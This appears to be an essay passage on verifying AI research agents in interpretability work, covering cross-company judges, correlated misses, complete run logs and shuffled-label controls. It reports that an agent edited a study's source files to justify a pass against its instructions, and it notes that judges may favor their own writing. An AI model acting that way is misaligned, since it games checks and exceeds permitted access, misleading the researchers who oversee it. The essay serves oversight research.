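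Running the code isn't a complete safeguard. In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a study's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files.

Using models from different companies should help. Mechanist's agents ran on Claude in its main projects, and GPT-5.4 reviewed their work. Khan and colleagues had one judge from OpenAI and one from Google score each explanation and kept the lower score, because language models can favor their own writing. Keeping the lower score protects against a single lenient judge, but not against an error that both judges miss. Models from different companies have probably learned from many of the same interpretability papers, so they may all accept a mistaken idea that is common in those papers. Human reviewers who trained in the same field have this problem too.

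A researcher can measure how often checkers miss the same errors by planting errors in a set of studies and recording which ones each checker catches. Two checkers that each catch 70% of the errors will both miss 9% of them if their misses are independent, and 30% if they always miss the same ones.

### What a complete log would allow

The sarcasm researcher's figure omitted the 35 other sites she had tried. If an agent had done the search, its log would list all 36, and a reader could correct for the number tried. Fei and colleagues could count the 128 submissions to the hidden test set because the agent's files recorded them. They also found that most of the evidence against the agents' claims was already in the files from the same run. Software could therefore compare a report with its log before publication and flag any number that no analysis produced.

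A log records only the analyses that an agent ran, but the problem of forking paths also involves the ones it would have run on different data. Nobody can observe these for a human researcher, who can't repeat her own study 100 times without remembering the earlier attempts, but a researcher can observe them for an agent by rerunning it. The sarcasm researcher could shuffle the labels "sarcastic" and "sincere" so that they meant nothing, then have the agent repeat the whole study, including choosing the site and deciding when to stop. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend this kind of control, which covers every step of the analysis. If the agent reported a sarcasm direction in 30 of 100 shuffled studies, its report of one on the real data would be weak evidence, however small the p-value. The agent might notice that the labels were nonsense, though, and act differently than it would on real data.

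A researcher could still run an agent ten times and publish only one log, which would look complete. To prevent this, the agent's software would have to send a record of every run to a server the researcher doesn't control. Registering a final test on an unreleased model would also limit what the extra runs could achieve. Neither measure would record the ideas the researcher tried by hand before writing the agent's instructions.

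Logs are also long. The 800 runs that Fei and colleagues studied contain about 73,000 actions, such as running a command or opening a file. Few people would read that much, so another AI agent would probably have to, and its blind spots would again affect the check. Counting the attempts is also difficult because similar analyses are not independent. The researcher can avoid the count by testing the agent's final choice once on held-out prompts.
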